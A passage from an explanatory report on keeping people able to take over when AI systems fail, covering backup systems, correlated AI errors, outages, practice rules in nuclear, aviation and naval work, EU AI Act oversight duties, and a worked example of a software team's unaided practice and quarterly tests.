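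People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so someone who always knew whom to trust could have answered about 78% correctly. But the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to when to trust it. Experts might have done better than the participants, although a stronger AI would probably have made fewer errors for them to correct.

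This is good evidence against having people routinely overrule a better AI, but weaker evidence against keeping a reserve, because the AI was working in all these experiments. When the AI is down, there may be no alternative to a person who gets 55% right. People can also practise without making the firm's output worse, for example by working through a case independently while the firm uses the AI's answer. This takes staff time, but wherever it teaches people enough, the firm can avoid the loss of output in Singh and colleagues' model.

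The objection is much stronger where people were never good at the task. Tossing a coin would identify 50% of the hotel reviews correctly, so people who get 55% right are hardly worth paying for as a fallback. There will be more such tasks if AI takes on work that no person could do or check, and an organisation needs a different kind of protection for that work.

Average accuracy can also hide what people contribute. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in fields such as radiology, it may be worth involving people who lower average accuracy if they prevent a few disastrous errors. Their ability to prevent those errors has to be tested, since someone who misses ordinary errors may well miss disastrous ones too.

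### A second system, a delay or a shutdown

An organisation with a second AI may need fewer skilled people, or none. Gan and Gan subtract the second system's contribution from the expertise required of people. If a backup checker with a squared d' of 4 keeps running, reviewers who must catch 90% of errors need expertise of 4.31 instead of 8.31. A backup with a squared d' of 8.31 would meet the target with untrained staff.

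Using a second AI system as a backup fails if both systems go down together. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) reported that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down on the morning of 3 September 2026. According to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, the providers identified no common cause, so it may have been a coincidence. The amount of downtime to plan for depends heavily on whether outages are linked. If two services are each down 1% of the time, both are down for about 53 minutes a year if they fail independently, and about 88 hours if they always fail together.

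A second system may also make the same mistakes as the first. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had various coding agents write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They ran a million test cases on each of the 48 versions that passed an initial check. In 429 of those cases, two or more versions failed, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

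Taking the majority answer from three versions still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible trios never failed. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which people might misread too. In the original version of this experiment, published in 1986, programs written by different people also tended to fail together, so a human reviewer is not automatically an independent check.

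*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models were both wrong on one dataset, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A second AI may therefore become a less independent check as models improve.

In an ordinary outage, it matters little if the backup AI has the same blind spots as the main system. If the backup keeps running and is about as good, the work continues at its usual quality. Shared blind spots matter when an organisation has stopped trusting its AI because of a particular kind of error, since the replacement may make the same one. People are then a better fallback, as long as they can recognise the error.

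Waiting is often cheaper than either a second system or a skilled team. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reported that OpenAI marked its part of the September outage as resolved within hours. Most companies could postpone their code changes for that long and let the AI clear the backlog afterwards. Waiting fails if the harm grows in the meantime, for example when attackers are exploiting an unpatched security hole. It also fails if nobody knows when the AI will return, or if the checker has failed silently, so nobody knows to wait.

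Suspending the whole service prevents any more of the errors the organisation is worried about. This works well for an online shop that discovers its AI has been setting the wrong prices, because the shop loses only a day's sales. It fails where people depend on the service, as in a hospital, or where stopping safely takes skill. An organisation that has lost its experts may not know how to shut down an industrial process without damaging it.

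An organisation can also use these measures in sequence. If a backup system can do the work for the four periods that retraining takes, the organisation needs people who can learn the job in that time and someone who can still teach it, rather than a starting stock of 1.372, or even of 1.

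## Practice rules and working arrangements that keep people able to take over

Regulators of nuclear plants and airlines set a minimum amount of recent practice, and anyone who falls below it has to stop doing the job until they have caught up. These regulators don't calculate a reserve of skill the way Gan and Gan propose.

### Shifts and tests for reactor operators

To keep an active licence, an operator at a US nuclear power plant must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter, which is about a ninth of full-time work. An operator who works fewer must complete 40 hours on shift under the direction of a licensed colleague before resuming the job. Those hours must include a tour of the whole plant and the handovers between shifts, which help the operator learn the plant's current state. These rules are in *Licenses*, a part of the Code of Federal Regulations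 (Title 10, sections 55.53 and 55.59, as of August 2026). At research reactors and others that don't generate power, the minimum is four hours a quarter.

An operator could spend all those hours watching automatic systems, and Bainbridge thought watching would not preserve skill. But operators must also practise specific tasks. Every year they practise starting up the reactor, shutting it down, controlling the water supply to the steam generators by hand, and dealing with losses of coolant and of electrical power. Every two years they practise dealing with other events, including the failure of an automatic system that controls the nuclear reaction. They can practise on a simulator if it closely resembles their plant.

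Operators also take a written examination and an annual operating test, so the plant can check whether practice has worked. Those with poor results get accelerated retraining. The rules include no explanation of why seven shifts are enough, so the number is probably a practical judgement rather than the result of an experiment.

### Three landings in 90 days

*Pilot qualification* (Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 121.439) requires anyone serving as a required pilot on a US airline flight to have made three takeoffs and landings in that type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. Pilots can make them in an approved simulator. Those who miss the deadline must make three takeoffs and landings under supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure and an instrument landing in the poorest conditions the airline may land in.

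The US landing minimum does less to prevent deskilling than the reactor rule because it doesn't require pilots to land by hand, or to fly any other part of a flight without the autopilot. A pilot can easily meet it and still be out of practice. The long-haul pilots whom Haslbeck and Hoermann tested had made about three landings in the previous 30 days, roughly three times the minimum, but flew less precisely than their short-haul colleagues.

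The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, has tried to fill this gap mainly with advice. Its *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) reported that pilots were making more errors in manual flying and encouraged airlines to give them more opportunities to practise. The more specific *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) recommends that pilots sometimes fly the whole departure and arrival by hand, and perhaps the whole flight. The captain should decide when this is safe, considering the weather, the traffic and how tired the crew is.

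The FAA also advises airlines against quotas, such as 10 hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. This is sensible because a pilot short of hours at the end of the month might switch off the autopilot in bad weather. But without a set number of hours, it is hard to tell whether pilots are getting enough practice.

The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) keeps this advice and adds that airlines should regularly evaluate how well pilots fly by hand. Neither this guidance nor similar recommendations from EASA, the European regulator, are legally binding. However, US airlines must legally train pilots in certain manual skills, including recovering from a stall and flying without reliable speed readings, both of which the crew of Air France 447 needed.

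### The audit of manual flying

*Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA could not tell how often airline pilots flew by hand. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but they had no industry-wide data to check this. The auditors visited nine airlines, picked at random from 81, and found that only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot.

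Two airlines discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions three years into the FAA's campaign to encourage it. One of them allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, and its managers admitted that their pilots rarely if ever flew in such environments. None of the airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how long pilots had to fly manually.

The tests weren't a reliable check either. A pilot who examined others for the FAA told the auditors that most of those being tested turned on the autopilot as soon as they could, to reduce the risk of a mistake. An examiner who allows this learns little about how well the pilot would fly without automation.

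The auditors recommended standards for judging whether pilots get enough opportunities to practise. The FAA agreed and pointed to its new training rule, but the auditors kept the recommendation open because the FAA had not explained how it knew the extra training would be enough. Airlines may have improved in the ten years since. Other employers could still easily make the same mistake by encouraging staff to work without AI but never recording how often they do. Most could avoid this with little effort, because AI systems usually log when people use them.

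### The Navy brings back the stars

The US Navy had to restore a skill it had largely stopped teaching, which was finding a ship's position from the sun and stars. Satellite navigation had made this seem unnecessary. Arneson (2015), writing for the Navy in *Charting a New Course*, reports that one officer training programme dropped the subject in 2000 and the Naval Academy dropped it in 2006, but Laursen (2015), in *U.S. Navy Midshipmen Returning to the Sextant*, says the academy's courses ended in 1998.

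The US Naval Academy resumed teaching celestial navigation in the summer of 2015, partly because of the risk of cyberattacks. Satellites and a ship's electrical systems can also fail without an attack. Ryan Rogers, a naval officer at the academy, told a newspaper that the problem with relying on computers was that "there's no backup".

The new training is three hours within a navigation course, plus homework and tests. Students also see celestial navigation in use on summer cruises. Three hours are probably enough to understand the principles, but hardly enough to learn to find a ship's position reliably under pressure, and the skill will fade if officers don't use it afterwards. In *Celestial Navigation Letter*, a memo to a US senator, Freshley and Overland (2016) raised the concern that the Navy was still giving the training a low priority.

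They also worried that ships were not required to carry up-to-date paper charts. A navigator who can work out the ship's position still needs a chart to plot it on. Engineers who take over from an AI likewise need passwords, documentation and testing tools that work without the AI.

The Navy could at least teach celestial navigation from a standard textbook, but a company that loses the ability to diagnose faults in its own software can't buy one, because the knowledge may have existed only in the heads of the people who did the work.

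### Seven ways to keep people in practice with AI

Employers can reserve work for people in several ways, which protect different requirements for taking over and have different costs.

| Arrangement | What it mainly protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Periods or cases without AI | Skill | The extra output AI would have produced |
| Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's answer | Skill, and noticing the AI's errors | A person's time on every case |
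| Access to AI only after a number of unaided cases | Beginners' skill | Slower work by beginners at first |
| Rotating people between jobs | Awareness of the situation across the whole operation | Time for handovers |
| Simulator drills | Skill in rare events, and acting in time | Staff time |
| Planted errors | Noticing the AI's errors | Time to prepare them, and some risk that one escapes |
| Giving people the tasks they need to learn from | Skill | Slower or worse work on those tasks |

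Doctors' organisations and journals have recommended several of these arrangements. The European Society for Organ Transplantation's position paper, *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, recommends periodic "AI-off" practice, and *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* advises doctors to set aside time for work without AI. But researchers have barely measured the loss of skill that these arrangements are meant to prevent. The Association of American Medical Colleges says there is little evidence so far that AI will cause widespread deskilling among doctors, and *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* finds no direct evidence of deskilling among people who perform ultrasound scans.

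The best evidence for having people regularly work without AI is indirect. It comes from studies of pilots' recent practice, the three radiologists who stopped using AI, and the ten-minute return to manual work in the laboratory. None of these studies tested whether regular periods without AI preserve a skill.

Staff who can choose which cases to do by hand will probably pick the easy ones, much as the pilots switched on the autopilot during tests. But diagnostic skill seems to fade faster than routine skills, so an employer should include some difficult cases or choose the cases at random.

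### A first judgement without the AI

The case for recording a judgement before seeing the AI's is stronger, because doing so addresses automation bias directly. The British mammogram readers seem to have treated a missing mark as an all-clear, but a reader who has already noted a suspicious spot has a reason to doubt an AI that flags nothing. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) argues that trainees who always see the AI's list of possible diagnoses never practise making their own.

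If a person has to give a first judgement on every case, the AI no longer saves much work, because the person still has to think each case through. A hospital could reduce this work by asking for a first judgement on only one case in ten, chosen at random. Someone also has to check the first judgements against later diagnoses, in case people get careless. No long trial has shown that this arrangement preserves skill.

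Shell has one of the few documented practice rules at a company. It requires employees early in their careers to frame a problem before they use AI, according to Singh and colleagues, who cite the Boston Consulting Group. Framing a problem takes much less time than solving it, but employees who only do the framing may not learn to solve the problem, and may be unable to finish the work when the AI is unavailable.

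### Delaying access for beginners

If AI prevents beginners from learning, the obvious remedy is to let them learn without it first. *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests that hospitals should perhaps restrict trainees' access to AI until they have basic clinical competence. The trial with Turkish school students makes the idea plausible but didn't test it, because no student was given AI after learning the topic without it.

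Some institutions require trainees to complete a minimum number of cases without AI before they can use it, but a trainee can meet that minimum without doing the cases well. A test of unaided skill would be a better condition for access to AI, and quick learners wouldn't have to wait as long. Neither requirement would maintain the skill after the trainee gets access, so experienced staff would still need to practice without AI.

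A ban on AI use is also hard to enforce. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 85.5% of medical trainees already used AI tools for clinical decisions, academic writing or research, and 97.1% had received no formal instruction in AI. Shen and Tamkin couldn't fully enforce a ban even in hour-long pilots.

Hospitals and medical schools have begun to regulate AI, but mostly through general policies. Tsim and colleagues describe a five-step process for deciding on access at a medical school in Tennessee, a four-year AI curriculum at Dartmouth's medical school, and rules for clinical use at the hospital system Mass General Brigham. They note that such policies apply to whole groups and don't specify what a trainee should do when opening an AI tool before a particular task. The policies also contain little information about how much unaided practice anyone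 gets.

### Matching tasks to what people need to learn

Tomašev and colleagues propose that a system for delegating work should give some tasks to people even when AI would be more efficient, and should choose tasks for junior staff according to what they need to learn. Choosing tasks this way would make each hour of practice more useful than choosing them at random. The approach resembles the driving assistant that steers learners towards bends they can almost handle, but nobody has tested it in an ordinary workplace.

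Tsim and Gutoreva (2026), in *SCAN*, offer a more detailed way to choose, dividing tasks by what the learner knows. If the learner could not do a task even with help, AI does it. If the learner could do it with some help, AI supports them but they keep doing the thinking. If they could already do it alone, they may hand it to AI and check the result. Tasks that need professional judgement or personal responsibility stay with the learner and a human mentor.

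This is a sensible starting point for teaching, but it has two problems. The first is that learners have to know how good they are, and Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students in which at least 95% overestimated their performance. A supervisor or a test should therefore determine which category a task belongs in. The second problem is that people may hand over the tasks they can already do. An expert who always does so stops practising them, so the method could prevent never-skilling but still allow deskilling.

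### Drills, planted errors and rotation

Drills let people practise handling rare failures without harming real work. According to Gan and Gan, medical research has found that simulation with deliberate practice teaches some skills better than traditional clinical training. But the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General describes a 2013 NASA study in which airlines' scripted, predictable exercises did not seem to prepare pilots well for the same kinds of problems when they arose unexpectedly.

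The FAA therefore recommends including surprises. One of its examples is a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without the flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control. An AI team could similarly switch off a tool in the middle of a task, instead of announcing an "outage day" that everyone can prepare for.

Planted errors give people practice in noticing faults while the AI seems to be working properly, but do little to prepare them to do the whole job. The case for using planted errors rests mainly on economic theory, including the payment scheme of Yin and colleagues, and on well-established methods of measuring how well people detect errors.

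Rotation is useful where several people would have to take over together. If only one engineer knows how the billing software works, the team cannot take over while that engineer is on holiday. But people who rotate too often may never become good enough at any job to diagnose an unusual fault. Evidence is scarce, so it seems safer to rotate who keeps track of what is currently happening than to rotate specialists out of their specialities.

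### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

Few of these arrangements are legal requirements for work with AI, but the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 14 requires the company that provides such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. This includes helping them stay aware of automation bias and letting them override or stop the system. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

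Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to those that are part of products such as medical devices a year later. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Which date applies to an organisation depends on the amended text and the kind of system it uses.

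As Gan and Gan point out, the Act doesn't specify how overseers should maintain their competence when AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify that they would be competent while part of the automation is unavailable. This is probably because the Act covers very different jobs. Seven shifts a quarter makes sense in a reactor control room, but no single number would suit both recruiters and surgeons. The Act's oversight rules also cover a running system, not the work that has to continue after someone stops it.

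A court or regulator could still decide that "necessary competence" means current competence, not competence when the overseer was appointed. An employer with recent results from tests taken without AI would then have much better evidence than one with a five-year-old training certificate.

### A ten-person software team

The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include writing ordinary software, so most software teams have to set their own rules. Suppose ten engineers, eight experienced and two beginners, maintain a payment service. AI agents write nearly all the changes, and an automated checker looks for faults. A serious fault would harm customers within a day, so if the AI became unavailable, the team couldn't wait for it to be restored.

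The team could divide its 400 working hours a week as follows. The hours are illustrative.

| Work | Who does it | Hours per week |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs and changes without AI | Experienced engineers for 4 hours each, beginners for 12 | 56 |
| Judging the 20 riskiest AI changes before seeing the checker's results | The reviewers, with 15 extra minutes per change | 5 |
| Following the state of the service and briefing the others | A different engineer each week for 4 hours, then half an hour for all ten | 9 |
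| Planting faults and discussing who caught them | Two engineers, who change each week | 5 |
| Quarterly unaided test, averaged over 13 weeks | Everyone | 8 |
| Work with AI | Everyone | 317 |

The unaided work includes some faults whose cause nobody knows yet, because diagnosis is the skill the team would need most. A senior engineer picks tasks that are a little difficult for the beginners. The beginners get AI help with a type of task once they have shown they can do it alone.

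Each week's briefing covers which changes are half finished, what the AI altered and what is likely to break next. The engineer who gives it has to explain and defend these predictions, not just keep a log. The release system blocks every planted fault, so any that reviewers miss can't reach customers. If the AI fails, the team immediately postpones all non-urgent changes to give people more time to catch up.

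All this takes 83 hours a week, or 21% of the team's time. Suppose an engineer gets ten times as much done with AI as without it, as in the earlier example of the five engineers. The 56 unaided hours then produce as much as 5.6 hours with AI, so the team gives up the output of about 77 AI-assisted hours a week, or 19%. The loss is smaller if the team wouldn't have enough useful changes to make with AI in those hours.

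Many companies would consider this too expensive. A team that could safely suspend its service for a week might have only four experienced engineers practice, for four hours a week each, and test only those four. That would take about 20 hours a week, or 5% of the team's time, but the beginners would get no unaided work to learn from.

Nobody knows whether four hours a week is enough, so the team has to test it. Four hours a week adds up to 52 hours a quarter, close to the reactor operators' minimum, but there is no reason to think programmers need the same amount of practice.

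### The team's quarterly test

Everyone spends one working day per quarter on the test, without AI or the automated checker. Colleagues from another team spend 24 hours preparing it, because the test wouldn't be fair if the people taking it had written it. The engineers know the date but not the tasks.

| Time | Task | What the team records |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | Review 20 unfamiliar changes, half of which contain a known fault | Faults caught and sound changes wrongly rejected |
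| 2 hours | Find and repair an unknown fault in a copy of the service | Whether the repair works, and how long it took |
| 2 hours | Take over a change that an AI agent left half finished | Whether the engineer can say what is done and what is missing, and finish it |
| 1 hour | Go through the results together | What to practise next |

People know when the tools are off, so working without them doesn't test whether they notice a silent failure. To test that, on an ordinary day each quarter, the team leader hides the checker's warnings for one part of the code and measures how long it takes anyone to notice. The leader still sees the warnings and stops any dangerous change.

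The ten engineers together review 100 faulty and 100 sound changes. By Gan and Gan's method, this is enough to measure the team roughly, but far too little to judge one person. An engineer who catches half of all faults in the long run could easily catch two to eight out of ten by luck. The team should therefore combine each person's results over a year, and look at individual results as well as the average.

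The results also help the team decide what to change. If people still find faults well but take longer to pick up half-finished work, better briefings will probably help more than extra programming practice. If repairs take longer each quarter, the engineers need more unaided work, especially on faults with an unknown cause. An engineer who has done almost no unaided work for a quarter could follow the reactor operators' rule and spend 40 hours working without AI alongside a colleague before the team relies on them in an outage.
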